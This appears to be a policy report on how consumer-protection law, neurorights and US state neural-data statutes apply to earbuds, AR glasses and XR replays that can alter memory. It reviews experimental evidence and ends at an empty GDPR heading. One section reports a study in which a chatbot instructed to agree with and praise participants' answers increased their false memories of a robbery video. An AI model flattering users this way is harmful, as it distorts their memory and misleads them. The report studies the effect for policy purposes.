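# How consumer-protection law and neurorights apply to technologies that influence memory and cognition

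## Devices, legal terms and three test cases

Earbuds, headsets, smart glasses and AI assistants can affect what people notice and later remember. Some earbuds play sounds in time with the sleeper's brain waves. Glasses with a display add images to the wearer's view, and software turns recorded conversations into summaries that people may consult instead of their own memory. Consumer-protection law, most of which is older than these devices, limits what businesses may do to the people who buy and use their products. Neurorights, a newer idea, are proposed or enacted rights that protect the brain and mind against access and interference. Whether either covers a product that changes a memory depends a good deal on how the product works and which part of remembering it affects.

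### How memories form and change

Long-term memory has three stages. Encoding forms a memory during an event from what the senses take in, storage keeps it over time, and retrieval is the later recall or recognition of it. *Memory Manipulations in Extended Reality* (Bonnail, Tseng and colleagues, 2023) examines each stage for its weak point.

Attention is the weak point when memories are encoded. The senses take in far more at any moment than anyone will remember, and people form stronger memories of what they attend to. Someone who puts down their keys while thinking about a phone call may have no idea where the keys are an hour later, because they barely encoded the location. A device can therefore influence memory without any access to the brain, simply by making one thing in view more noticeable than the things around it.

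During storage, the brain keeps stabilising a new memory for hours and days after the event, a process psychologists call consolidation. Some of this happens in slow-wave sleep, the deepest stage, when brain activity falls into large, slow waves. Makers of sleep devices target those waves.

People reconstruct a past event when they recall it, and new information can become part of the memory. Leading questions can introduce such information, and experiments on false memory have found that doctored photographs can too. Bonnail and colleagues expect extended reality (XR) to do this more effectively than photographs. XR covers virtual reality, which replaces what the user sees, and augmented reality, which adds to it or alters it. A person who replays a past event in a headset sees the scene around them again.

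In three workshops, twelve XR and memory researchers imagined what the technology could do. Their 48 scenarios fall into three groups. Augmented reality is mostly used to steer attention while a memory is being encoded, and virtual reality is mostly used to alter a recording of an event so that it overwrites the original memory. In a smaller third group, the technology acts just before retrieval, for instance by hiding objects in the wearer's view that would bring back something the wearer wants to forget. The scenarios are informed speculation, since nobody in the workshops measured an effect. Of the 22 scenarios that the experts discussed in depth, 13 had a benign purpose.

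Bonnail and colleagues also explain why a seller might care about memories. People use them to keep a steady sense of who they are, get on with others, and decide what to do next, including what to buy. An altered memory can therefore lead to a purchase weeks later. It can also change how someone thinks of a friend or of themselves without affecting any purchase, and laws about buying and selling are hard to apply in that case.

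### Measuring and changing, sensory and direct

Neurotechnology means devices and methods that measure the nervous system or act on it, and a device need not do both. *Brain-sensing headphones know when your focus starts to drift* (White, 2026) describes the Neurable One headphones, which fall on the measuring side. Their twelve sensors record the brain's electrical activity, a method called electroencephalography (EEG), and the headphones report focus and fatigue to the wearer, who decides what to do about it. Glasses that highlight objects fall on the acting side, because they can change what someone remembers without measuring anything in the nervous system.

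A sleep device with sensors and a speaker works in a loop: it measures, plays a sound, and measures again. *Governing neuro-AI*, a September 2026 statement from the European Commission's Ethics Advice Mechanism, warns that systems combining AI with neurotechnology could infer hidden mental states and shape cognition through continuous feedback. It calls for governance that looks beyond data, and adds that many of these capabilities are still unevenly developed. A rule about collecting brain data does not apply when a device changes a memory without collecting any.

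The other distinction is between sensory influence, which reaches the brain through sights, sounds, touch or words, and direct stimulation, which applies electrical, magnetic or similar energy to the nervous system. Both routes can lead to much the same result. *SmartSleep*, a white paper from the electronics company Philips by Mahadevan and Garcia-Molina, lists electric, magnetic and auditory methods side by side as ways to enhance slow-wave sleep.

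Lawmakers still have reason to treat the routes differently. A ban on every sound or image that alters brain activity would cover music, billboards and school lessons. A ban on direct stimulation alone would be much easier to draft but would miss every product described below. The route is also a poor guide to whether people know what is happening to them, since a sleeping person may notice neither the noise nor the current.

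### What is on sale in 2026

The American company NextSense launched Smartbuds, which have six EEG sensors, on February 9, 2026. SoundGuys' *NextSense Smartbuds bring EEG brain sensors to wireless earbuds* (2026) calls them the first truly wireless earbuds with built-in EEG sensors. The list price was $399.99, with an early offer of $249, but they cost $299 by August, when Plante (2026) tried a pair for *I Tested Brain-Adaptive Earbuds to See If They Could Improve My Sleep*. The earbuds use the electrical signal to detect light sleep, deep sleep and waking. When deep sleep begins, they play short bursts of pink noise, which sounds like steady rain. Caitlin Shure, NextSense's head of product, writes in *What is slow wave boost?* that the aim is to strengthen and extend the slow waves "without you ever noticing it's happening". She means this as reassurance, but changing brain activity without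 the user noticing is also what worries people about such devices.

NextSense's claims go beyond what its earbuds have been observed to do. In Shure's *How Smartbuds improve your sleep*, the company connects slow waves with memory consolidation. Its chief executive goes further in Tom's Guide's *It's added a literal hour to my sleep*, citing studies in which slow waves lead to better memory the next day. Both claims are about slow waves in general. In the company's own 106 nights of testing, reported in TWICE's *NextSense Launches EEG Smartbuds*, slow-wave activity rose and nearly half of the participants said they slept better or much better, but neither result measures memory. NextSense claims less about what the earbuds can detect. Shure's *Can Smartbuds read my thoughts?* answers no and adds that EEG picks up only broad patterns such as deep sleep.

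The Canadian company InteraXon has sold its Muse headband, which also records EEG, since 2014. During meditation, the headband changes the sound the user hears as the brain signal changes, so that the user can learn to control the signal. For sleep, a press release carried by Fitt Insider describes audio cues that follow the user's brain activity to reinforce slow-wave sleep and pause automatically at signs of disturbance. The startup Elemind also has a headband, which MIT News describes as playing sound aligned with brain waves to bring on sleep faster.

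InteraXon has stronger evidence that its Muse headband can measure sleep than that it can improve attention. The company cites a 2025 journal article in which the headband's sleep staging agreed 88 to 96 percent of the time with a full laboratory sleep study, about as well as two human technicians agree with each other. Muse's *Neue Analyse zeigt* presents the company's own analysis of 189 users, in which regular training predicted sharper attention better than age did. However, people who train regularly may well have had better attention to begin with. The company also calls Muse a general wellness product and says it is not a medical device, which keeps its claims outside the stricter standards for medical evidence.

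A year-long investigation by the magazine *Science* found that InteraXon, which makes the Muse headband, had used about 50,000 hours of customers' EEG recordings to train an AI model without explicitly telling them, as Bradbury reports in *Muse sleep band users weren't told their brain data was training AI* (2026). The company had removed names and email addresses. It agreed that it should have told users, and it rewrote its privacy policy. The practice extends beyond InteraXon. Of 57 companies that collect brain data, only six explicitly promised not to sell it. Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models* puts the industry's holdings at tens of millions of hours. The complaint against InteraXon was about its use of the recordings, and the sounds that its headband plays to sleeping people drew no comparable scandal.

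Meta's wristband, the Meta Neural Band, works by electromyography (EMG), the recording of electrical activity in muscles. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026) describes it as detecting the intention to move before any visible movement. It does this by picking up signals that have already reached the muscles, not by reading the mind. Users in an early-access programme can write WhatsApp messages with a finger on any surface, and in January 2026 Meta showed a prototype that controls a car's entertainment system. The band comes with Meta's Ray-Ban Display glasses, which show messages and directions on a small screen in the right lens. Because the band measures but does not stimulate, any influence the two products have on memory would come from the glasses, through ordinary sight. Other large firms may follow with their own sensors. The think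 tank CFG notes that Apple has patented earbuds that read EEG.

Wearable recorders have no neural sensors. The electronics company Nothing will give details on December 8, 2026 of the Ear (note), a pair of earbuds with built-in AI notetaking (Bonifacic, 2026, *Nothing's Ear (note) is a pair of earbuds with built-in AI notetaking*). It records phone calls and in-person meetings (Diaz, 2026, *The Ear Note is Nothing's screenless AI recording device*). Anker has earbuds with a note-taking case (Bell, 2026, *Four new earbuds rethink fit, finishes and features*). The makers sell these devices as a convenience, and for most buyers they probably are one. But a summary of a meeting leaves things out, and someone who rereads it a month later may remember the meeting as the software described it. Bonnail and colleagues identify two risks from earlier research on relying on devices to remember: people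 retain less by themselves, and errors enter what they do remember.

### Consumer-protection law and neurorights

Consumer-protection law covers practices such as false advertising, hidden terms and pressure selling. In the United States, the main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it, and consumers cannot sue under it. State attorneys general enforce similar state laws, many of which let consumers sue. Davis Wright Tremaine considers Section 5 the only federal regulation of neural data for now, and a weak one, because it does not require companies to publish a privacy policy or delete data on request. In the European Union, the main law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which each member state has turned into national law. National authorities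 and courts enforce it, often after complaints from consumer groups or competitors, and the European Commission coordinates cross-border cases.

Neurorights come from human-rights thinking. The usual lists include mental privacy (protection against others learning what goes on in a person's mind), mental integrity (protection against others altering it without authorisation) and cognitive liberty (the person's own freedom to decide over it). Enforcement varies widely. Vermont's H. 814, which the governor signed in 2026, recognises a right to protection from unauthorised manipulation of brain activity, but Davis Wright Tremaine point out that it has no enforcement mechanism. According to Open Forum's *Your brain for sale*, Chile's Supreme Court found that the headset maker Emotiv had violated a user's constitutional right to mental integrity by using his brain data for research without his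 express consent. The court ordered the company to delete his data and stopped sales until it revised its privacy policies. This is the best-known ruling on mental integrity, but it concerns a device that measures brain activity, so it leaves open how the right would apply to a device that alters a person's mind.

### The three test cases

This report compares the laws by applying them to the same three invented products. In the earbud case, earbuds read brain signals during sleep and play sounds that strengthen selected memories, some chosen by advertisers. In the glasses case, augmented-reality glasses without neural sensors highlight some objects and dim others so that the wearer remembers a sponsor's products better. In the replay case, a headset app replays recorded events in altered form, and the user comes to remember the altered version but makes no purchase as a result.

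Each case has two versions. In the disclosed version, the maker tells the user plainly, before first use, what the product does to memory and who has a stake in it, and the user goes ahead. In the undisclosed version, the maker discloses none of this but makes no false statements. Ruling out false statements makes the cases harder, because they would be easy to attack under almost any consumer law.

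| Case | Stage of memory | Neural sensors | What the user knows if disclosed | What the user knows if undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earbuds | Storage, during sleep | Yes | Sounds strengthen selected memories, and advertisers choose some of them | The earbuds read brain signals and play sounds to improve sleep |
| Glasses | Encoding | No | The glasses highlight and dim objects so that the wearer remembers a sponsor's products | The glasses add useful information to the view |
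| Replay | Retrieval | None needed | The replay differs from the recording and may change the memory | The app replays recorded events |

The earbud case is the closest to a real product but is still some way off. Smartbuds already have the sensors and the sound, but pink noise does not favour one memory over another. NextSense has no advertisers choosing memories, and in *How we keep your data safe* (Shure) the company promises never to sell or share data without explicit consent. The glasses case needs a display that can pick out and darken objects across the whole view, which a small screen in one lens cannot do. The replay case needs little more than a headset, a recording and editing software.

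The following sections classify each version as covered, arguably covered or not covered. "Covered" means that the wording of a rule, on an ordinary reading, applies to the facts. "Arguably covered" means that the answer depends on a question of interpretation that courts and regulators have not settled. "Not covered" means that only a new rule would apply to the facts. A bill that has not passed is classified by what it would cover if it became law.

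## Evidence that devices and software change memory and attention

Each of the three test cases assumes that a product can change what its user remembers. Experiments confirm this for altered pictures and recordings, which the replay case relies on. There is decent evidence for sounds played during sleep, though the effects are small, and much less for glasses that steer attention.

### What the experts imagined

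Bonnail and colleagues built a framework from 48 scenarios that their experts imagined, none of which has a measured effect. They count something as an XR memory manipulation only if it exploits a weakness of memory and someone intends it to affect what the user remembers. They therefore excluded a scenario in which advertisements appear in the wearer's view, because its aim was to make brands visible. A full description of a manipulation has five parts: who manipulates whom and in which application, the weakness of memory involved, the technical means, what the memory does for the person, and the final goal.

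The framework has three classes, based on when the manipulation happens. Of the 22 scenarios the experts discussed in depth, six take place at encoding. In "This You Should Remember", Louise wears augmented-reality glasses that frame whatever an AI system selects as worth remembering and blur the rest. Two take place shortly before retrieval. In "AR Eraser", Alex uses glasses to hide all reminders of a former partner, including the bench where they first kissed. The other 14 take place at retrieval. In "Buy a Friend", Jim, who missed Jenny's party, uses his premium account on a virtual-reality social network to insert a figure of himself into the recording she shared. When Jenny revisits the party, she sees him there and may later remember him attending.

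Louise's glasses work like those in the glasses case but have no sponsor, and Jenny's recording is close to the replay case. The earbud case fits the framework badly because it involves no extended reality (XR), and because the class for manipulations between encoding and retrieval is about forgetting, whereas the earbuds strengthen memories.

Bonnail and colleagues also describe how people might end up in this situation. An attacker could trick them into installing malware, or someone with authority over them, such as a carer, could control the device. They could also agree to the manipulation in return for a free service, much as people now give up their data to use social media. In six of the 22 scenarios, users manipulate their own memories on purpose.

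### Mistaking virtual events for real ones

When people remember something, they infer where the memory came from, largely from how much detail it contains about sights, sounds and surroundings. They sometimes get it wrong, a mistake psychologists call source confusion. A headset supplies more of this detail than a photograph, so one would expect it to cause more confusion.

One experiment that Bonnail and colleagues cite tested whether virtual reality can give children false memories. The researchers assigned 55 preschool and elementary-school children to one of four conditions involving an event that had never happened: no activity, imagining the event, watching another child do it in virtual reality, or watching a virtual version of themselves do it. They questioned the children beforehand, right afterward and about five days later. Elementary-school children who had watched themselves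 formed significantly more false memories than those with no activity, as did those who had only imagined the event. Preschool children formed false memories about equally often in all four conditions.

Adults make the same kind of mistake, though less dramatically. Rubo, Messerli and Munsch (2021), in *The human source memory system struggles to distinguish virtual reality and reality*, showed 19 people animal figurines for five seconds each, some as physical models and others in a headset or on a monitor. After every 30 figurines, participants said how they had seen each one. They wrongly called 17.5 percent of the headset figurines real, compared with 11.1 percent of the monitor figurines. They were also most overconfident about their memories from the headset. The sample is small because the pandemic cut recruitment short, but Bonnail, Frommel and colleagues (2024), in *Was it Real or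 Virtual?*, also found this confusion in a laboratory study of 29 people.

Remembering where one saw a plastic animal is quite different from remembering one's own life. *VR Side-Effects* (Cheymol and Lopes, 2025) tested a situation closer to ordinary use. The researchers had 24 adults search a real meeting room for plastic balls for four minutes, without telling them that the study was about memory. One group then played a puzzle game in a headset. The other group searched for balls again in a virtual copy of the room, in which the researchers had moved six objects, added six and altered eight. Afterwards, outside the room, everyone had to recall the real one.

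People who had been in the altered copy placed two of the six moved objects, a fire extinguisher and a cup, closer to their virtual positions than the puzzle players did. The other four objects showed no such shift. The groups also did not differ significantly in how often they "remembered" objects that existed only in the copy, or in their recall of colours, shapes and whether a box was open. Cheymol and Lopes suspect that earlier experiments found more confusion because participants had to stare at each object. That seems plausible, and it means that figures from such experiments probably overstate the effect of casual headset use.

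Immersion alone may also have little effect on memory. In *Viewing mock crimes in virtual reality increases presence without impacting memory* (2025), people who watched a staged crime in a headset felt more present than people who watched it on video, but the two groups did not differ significantly in what they remembered. The content probably matters more than the headset. Bonnail and colleagues cite an experiment by Cuperus and colleagues, the closest to the replay case, that altered virtual replays of people's sports performances. The altered replays changed how participants remembered their performance and how competent they felt, effects that matter even without a purchase.

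### Edited pictures and misleading questions

Researchers were planting false memories long before headsets became common. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known demonstration, in which a quarter of participants came to remember getting lost in a shopping mall as children, although it had never happened. In a larger replication, the figure was 35 percent. In a pooled analysis of eight such studies, with 423 participants, the average was 30.4 percent. Unlike software, these methods required time and skilled interviewers.

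In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested AI-edited media on 200 American adults, divided into four groups of 50. All participants viewed 24 photographs in two minutes, then played Pac-Man for two minutes. Each group then saw a different second set: the same photographs, the photographs with half edited by AI, five-second AI videos made from the originals, or AI videos made from the edited set. The edits included changing a woman's expression and adding a military vehicle. Finally, participants answered questions about the original photographs.

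The control group, which saw the original photographs twice, gave an average of 2.3 wrong answers about the 12 photographs that the researchers had chosen to edit. Seeing the edited photographs raised the average to 3.8, and seeing videos of the edited photographs raised it to 4.6, about twice the control group's average. Videos of unedited photographs made little difference (2.8). People who saw videos of edited photographs were also about a fifth more confident in their false memories than the control group was in its own.

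The doubling amounts to only between two and three extra mistakes in 12. The pictures showed strangers and public scenes that participants had no reason to care about and had seen for about five seconds each. Some participants may have forgotten the original and guessed from the version they saw last. Participants were tested within minutes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the false memories would have lasted.

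Chan and colleagues showed 200 people a silent two-and-a-half-minute video of an armed robbery, tested their memory of it, and tested them again later. Before the first test, three of the four groups answered misleading questions, while the fourth went straight to the test. One question was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. The percentages below are the average share of five false details that people accepted.

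| What came between the video and the test | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| A written survey with misleading questions | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| A chatbot asking the same questions | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| A chatbot that also agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Misleading questions caused most of the false memories, as psychologists would have expected from experiments in the 1970s. The last chatbot caused more because Chan and colleagues had instructed it to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. If someone accepted the false claim about a car, it praised their attention to detail and explained how useful the camera footage would be. This is fairly strong evidence that a flattering chatbot can make a false memory more likely than the same questions would alone. It provides little evidence about chatbots without such instructions.

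A week later, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot still accepted as many false details as before, and with more confidence than the control group. The gap between the two groups had shrunk from about 26 percentage points to 16 because the control group made more mistakes as time passed.

A follow-up is closer to what AI note-takers do. In *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had 180 people read an article. Some then read an honest or misleading summary of it, while others discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, the misleading versions also made people less confident about details they had right. It lists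 as weaknesses that the test was immediate and that the article had no personal relevance to participants. Someone who reads a faulty summary of their own meeting can check it against what they remember, though they may not remember much after a month.

### Sounds that strengthen chosen memories

The technique behind the earbud case already exists and is called targeted memory reactivation. A person learns something while awake, in the presence of a particular sound or smell. During sleep, a researcher presents the same cue again, faintly enough not to wake the person. The sleeping brain replays some recent memories anyway, and the cue makes it more likely to replay the associated one. *An update on recent advances in targeted memory reactivation during sleep* (Carbone and Diekelmann, 2024) reviews the research, which has grown quickly over the past decade and covers facts, skills and emotional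 memories.

The most interesting experiment for advertisers tested whether hearing the names of snacks during sleep changes people's preferences. In *Promoting subjective preferences in simple economic choices during nap*, Ai, Yin and colleagues (2018) asked 92 adults how much they would pay for each of 60 familiar snacks, playing each snack's name as it appeared on a screen. Then 47 of the participants took a 90-minute nap, during which the researchers played the names of eight snacks ten times each. The other 45 heard eight names while awake. After a break, all the participants priced the snacks again and chose between pairs that they had originally valued about equally. The researchers had replayed the name of only one snack in each pair.

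The nappers' prices rose by 8.3 percent more for the named snacks than for the others, or about 0.6 yuan on an average price of 7. In the pairs, they picked the named snack 59.4 percent of the time. People who had heard the names while awake picked it 52.5 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. An effect of this size would not make anyone buy a snack they disliked, but it could be worth money to a company that sells snacks to millions of people.

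Ai and colleagues measured preferences, not memory, and did so the same day, so the effect may not have lasted the week. They also had to link each name to a snack before the nap. An advertiser could often skip that step, because people already associate a brand name or a jingle with the product.

The researchers also recorded brain activity in 23 of the nappers. Those whose slow brain waves responded more strongly to the names later increased what they would pay by more. If this finding is replicated, earbuds with EEG sensors could in principle detect overnight which sounds were having an effect and play those more often.

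Most of this research took place in laboratories, with an experimenter watching the sleeper's brain waves. *Promoting vocabulary learning during sleep at home using closed‐loop targeted memory reactivation* (Salfi, D'Atri and colleagues, 2025) describes a study done in participants' homes without an experimenter. In the evening, 24 young adults learned Italian translations for 40 invented words, then slept wearing an EEG headband called the Dreem 2. When the headband detected slow waves, a loudspeaker played a word from a set of 20 of the 40, and each word in the set was played about eight times over the night. By morning, recall had risen by 8.6 percent for the words played during sleep and fallen by 4.6 percent for the rest, though the fall was not statistically significant.

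By itself, the headband could play only short bursts of pink noise, the same kind of sound that Smartbuds use. Salfi and colleagues used that signal to trigger a small box on the nightstand, which held the recorded words and a loudspeaker. Turning a general sleep aid into a device that favours particular memories therefore took only modest engineering. But the study lasted one night and tested good sleepers who had a bedroom to themselves. The analysis left out seven of the 31 people who enrolled, mostly because of technical problems or poor signals.

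Playing sounds during sleep to strengthen memory is also less reliable at home than in a laboratory. In *Effects of targeted memory reactivation during sleep at home*, Göldi and Rasch (2019) found that the benefit depended on whether the sounds disturbed people's sleep and whether people had got used to them. Salfi and colleagues report that in some earlier home trials, the sounds woke people up and made their memory worse. A company that played advertisers' sounds all night might leave its customers tired and remembering less.

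Memories of one's own life are harder to influence than vocabulary or snack preferences. The best evidence on them comes from imagery rescripting, a therapy in which people imagine a distressing memory again but change how it goes. In *Targeted memory reactivation during sleep improves emotional memory modulation following imagery rescripting* (2024), 80 healthy volunteers went through the therapy and then slept at home in an EEG headband for two to five nights. Some heard words from their revised memory as they slept, and the others heard neutral words or none. Those who heard their own words later found the memory less vivid and less distressing than the others did. The experiment shows that sounds during sleep can affect memories that matter to people, but it doesn't show what a stranger could do to an unwilling sleeper, because the volunteers had helped to write the new version and wanted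 it to work.

Nobody has shown that such sounds can erase a memory. In a 2021 experiment, *Sleep reactivation did not boost suppression-induced forgetting*, people practised suppressing certain word pairs and then, during a nap, heard cues linked to the suppression. The cues did not make them forget more. Strengthening some memories does not seem to weaken others either. In *Targeted Memory Reactivation during Nonrapid Eye Movement Sleep* (2024), people remembered the items without cues about as well as a separate group remembered them after a night without sounds. The cues strengthened the neutral parts of memories and left the negative parts unchanged. In the earbud case, people would probably remember the advertisers' products slightly better without forgetting anything else.

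### Highlighting things in view

There is less evidence for the glasses case, and it is less direct. Attention affects what people remember, and that finding is about as well established as any in psychology. But it doesn't show whether a highlight in a pair of glasses shifts attention enough to change what someone remembers the next day.

The closest evidence on products comes from a computer-based experiment in *The Cue-Approach Task as a General Mechanism for Long-Term Non-Reinforced Behavioral Change* (2018). People looked at pictures of familiar snacks and pressed a button whenever a faint striped patch appeared over one. Later they chose between snacks that had appeared with the patch and similar snacks that had not. Among snacks they already liked, they chose the one that had appeared with the patch 61.7 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no effect. Among snacks they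 liked less, the figure was 55.6 percent, which could have been chance. The visual cue and button press were enough to shift choices without a reward or sales message. Glasses could supply the cue, but a wearer in a supermarket would not be pressing a button. The experiment also measured choices, not memories.

*The Effect of Augmented Reality on Involuntary Autobiographical Memory* (Petiot, Sauzeon and Dragicevic, 2025) tested how augmented reality affects memories of one's own life that come to mind without effort, as when a song brings back a holiday. Augmented reality about doubled the number of such memories under controlled conditions, when people encountered the same surroundings again immediately. It had no measurable effect in everyday settings, with a delay. Petiot and colleagues conclude that any effect may be modest and short-lived in most cases. This is only one study, but it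 is the most relevant one for a product that people would wear around town, and its result is a reason for caution about the glasses case.

Misleading someone on the spot is easier. heise online's *Researchers warn of visual attacks in Augmented Reality* describes a demonstration that Yanming Xiu and Maria Gorlatova of Duke University presented at a conference in 2025. Visitors looked at a miniature city through a Meta Quest 3 headset, and false virtual signs sent them the wrong way. The demonstration showed an effect on perception and behaviour in the moment, but did not measure what they remembered afterwards.

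### Do warnings help?

The disclosed version of each test case assumes that telling people about an influence makes a difference. It often does legally, but the little evidence available suggests that it probably doesn't protect their memory.

In the experiment with edited photographs, every participant knew that the second set consisted of "filtered" versions, and the pictures were labeled as AI-enhanced. The edits still distorted people's memories. The control group saw the label too, so the experiment did not measure how much worse the distortion would have been without it. The label also did not identify what had changed in each picture.

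General wariness did little to prevent these errors either. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found no significant link between false memories and people's scepticism about official information or their familiarity with AI filters. In the robbery experiment, people who knew more about AI technology were more likely to form false memories, although those with more experience of chatbots were less likely to. Rubo and colleagues told participants in advance that they would have to say where they had seen each figurine, but they still mistook about one in six of the virtual ones for real ones.

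*Trained but Still Tricked* (Buecken, Riesthuis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memory training protects people against false memories of their own past. The study used a procedure that plants such memories, with 294 participants. Before the final session, some received training meant to make them more alert to where a memory comes from, while the others did an unrelated task. In that session, 5.1 percent of the trained participants (seven people) reported false memories, compared with 2.9 percent of the others (four people). The training showed no benefit, but the numbers are far too small to conclude that it does harm. Both rates are also well below the 30 percent from the older interview studies, so how easily false memories can be planted depends a great deal on the method.

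Better warnings may be possible. Cheymol and Lopes suggest telling people about side effects before they put on a headset and again when they take it off, using a scale from "very common" to "very rare" like the one for medicines, but they did not test this. Petiot, Sauzéon and Dragicevic (2025), in *Using Visual Cues to Prevent Memory Confusion*, propose a way to test whether visual marks on virtual objects stop people from remembering them as real, but they have no results yet. A mark on each altered object would show people what to doubt, which a general notice cannot do, but it would not help someone who is asleep.

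### Do companies already do this?

None of these experiments shows that a company manipulates its customers' memories. The researchers chose the false details, controlled what participants saw and mostly tested them within a day. In the *Guardian*'s November 2025 article on UNESCO's standards for neurotechnology, the lawyer Kristen Mathews doubted that any firm manipulates cognition.

Doubts about manipulation are reasonable if the word means secretly changing people's memories for profit. There is no known case of a seller choosing which memories are strengthened while a customer sleeps, or of glasses that dim a competitor's products. Advertisers also have little reason to try this at present, because ordinary advertising already reaches people while they are awake, at a known price, and without requiring them to wear a headband while they sleep.

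The doubt goes too far, though, if it is applied to cognition in general. NextSense sells earbuds that are supposed to change brain activity during sleep, and it links that change to better memory. Customers want this effect, so few people would call it manipulation, but it is a commercial attempt to influence cognition. Some phones also alter the records that people later use to remember. Pataranutaporn and colleagues mention automatic filters that remove bystanders without keeping the original, and camera software that merges the best parts of several shots, so a family shown smiling together may never have smiled at the same moment. The makers presumably want nicer photographs and give no thought to memory, so the practice falls outside Bonnail and colleagues' definition, which requires intent. Even so, the experiment on edited photographs suggests that such changes could alter people's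 memories.

The lack of known cases is also weaker evidence than it seems. A person who chooses a snack 59 percent of the time instead of 52 cannot notice the difference in their own behaviour. Ai and colleagues could detect it only because they had a comparison group. An outsider who suspected a company would need to compare users who received a sponsor's cue with users who did not, and the company would hold that data.

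## Neural data laws and what they leave out

American states have legislated on brain devices mostly through privacy law. State privacy statutes already classify some personal information, such as health conditions, precise location and religious beliefs, as "sensitive" and place extra duties on businesses that handle it. By December 2026, at least six states had given brain data similar protection. Such laws are easy to draft and hard to oppose in public. California's Senate, for example, passed its bill 38 to 0.

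The extra duties vary by state. In most of the six states, a business needs the consumer's consent before it processes sensitive data. In California, consumers can instead tell a business to use the data only for what an average customer would expect of the product. *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) points out that this right applies only when the business uses the data to infer characteristics about the person. Congress has passed no comparable law, though the MIND Act, a Senate bill, would have the FTC study the question (Inside Privacy, 2025).

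### Six definitions

An EEG recording from a sleep headband is neural data on any ordinary reading of these laws. The laws differ on whether they cover data from sensors elsewhere on the body and conclusions drawn from other kinds of data. In Colorado, coverage also depends on how the business intends to use the data.

| State and law | In force from | What the law protects | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|---|
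| Colorado, HB 24-1058 | August 2024 | Information from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system that a device can process | Possibly, a requirement that the business use it for identification |
| California, SB 1223 | January 2025 | Information from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system | Excludes anything "inferred from nonneural information" |
| Montana, SB 163 | October 2025 | "Neurotechnology data": information that neurotechnologies capture, that comes from measuring either nervous system, or that relates to the activity of nerve cells | Excludes physical effects such as pupil dilation; duties may fall only on genetic-data businesses |
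| Connecticut, SB 1295 | July 2026 | Any information from measuring the central nervous system | Omits the peripheral nervous system |
| Delaware, HB 380 | January 2027 | Neural data, and inferences that reveal a sensitive category | Applies to businesses with data on 10,000 consumers, or 5,000 if they earn over 20% of revenue from selling data |
| Vermont, S.71 | January 2028 | Any information from measuring the central nervous system | Omits the peripheral nervous system; applies to businesses with sensitive data on 3,000 consumers, or that meet one of two other thresholds |

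The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is the nerves that connect them to the rest of the body. Meta's wristband reads electrical activity in the muscles of the arm, so the laws in Connecticut and Vermont, which protect only central nervous system data, probably don't cover it. California passed its law three days after Meta showed the wristband in 2024, according to Stanford Law School's *What Are Neural Data?* (2024).

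California's definition probably includes the band's data, but a company could argue otherwise. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1223* (2024), gives "motor activity" as an example of nonneural information, and a sensor on a muscle arguably records just that. The better answer is that the band picks up the electrical signal, sometimes before any movement happens. The company would have a stronger argument in Montana, where the statute lists motor activity among the exclusions.

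Including the peripheral nerves risks making the definition of neural data too broad, because these nerves take part in nearly everything the body does. Victory notes that, read literally, the definition could cover data produced by moving a computer mouse or wearing a smartwatch. California therefore excludes data inferred from nonneural sources. The committee called this exclusion necessary because all human behaviour results from nervous system activity, so without it almost any measurement of a person could count as sensitive.

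The line between neural and nonneural data is less clear than it seems, because even brain scanners rarely measure neurons directly. EEG picks up electrical activity at the scalp, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow and oxygen. The committee treats these indirect measurements as neural and effects further downstream, such as breathing rate, as nonneural. Montana's law draws the same line. Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm, gives the example of someone taking a memory test in an EEG headset. The law protects the electrical signals but not a record of the person sweating, although both might show that a question upset them. Victory objects that a company can infer the same emotion from heart rate, breathing and speech, and may learn more that way.

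EBRAINS's *Mind Your Mind Guide* (2026) explains that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, uses the term "indirect neural data" for data from eye tracking, heart rate monitors and facial expression analysis. The state laws exclude this data, and their definitions contain no such category.

Delaware comes closest to covering what companies infer about the mind. It widened its whole list of sensitive data to include inferences, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Updating the Delaware Personal Data Privacy Act*. Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026) explains that an inference counts when a business has "used [it] to reveal or identify" a sensitive category. This clearly helps someone whose shopping history reveals a pregnancy, but it may do less for mental privacy. The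 other states define "neural data" as a kind of measurement, not a kind of fact about a person. If Delaware's courts read the term the same way, a company that infers from your gaze that you like a certain brand has learned something about your mind without revealing any neural data.

Colorado's law may protect neural data only when a business uses it to identify someone. The act adds only one item, "biological data", to the state's list of sensitive data, and defines it as data about the body that a business uses or intends to use for identification. The definition ends by stating that biological data includes neural data. Victory concludes that the identification requirement applies to neural data too. If so, the law would protect very little, since companies do not currently identify people by their brain signals.

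Hunton's *Colorado Amends Privacy Act with H.B. 1058* points out that neural data has its own definition, which does not mention identification. The opening declaration of the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) gives this view some support. It lists biological data and neural data as separate additions, and says that neural data always contains information that may link it to an individual. That is probably what the legislators meant, but courts usually give more weight to a definition than to a declaration of purpose, so a company would still have an argument.

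Montana has the broadest definition, but its law may apply to almost no companies that make headbands. The Montana Legislature's *SB 163* (2025) added neurotechnology data to the state's Genetic Information Privacy Act. However, legislators did not change the wording that places the act's duties on organisations that sell genetic tests to consumers or that collect, use or analyse genetic data. Victory suspects an oversight. Until the legislature corrects it, a company that sells EEG headbands and handles no genetic data can argue that the law does not apply to it.

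### Brain data under the GDPR

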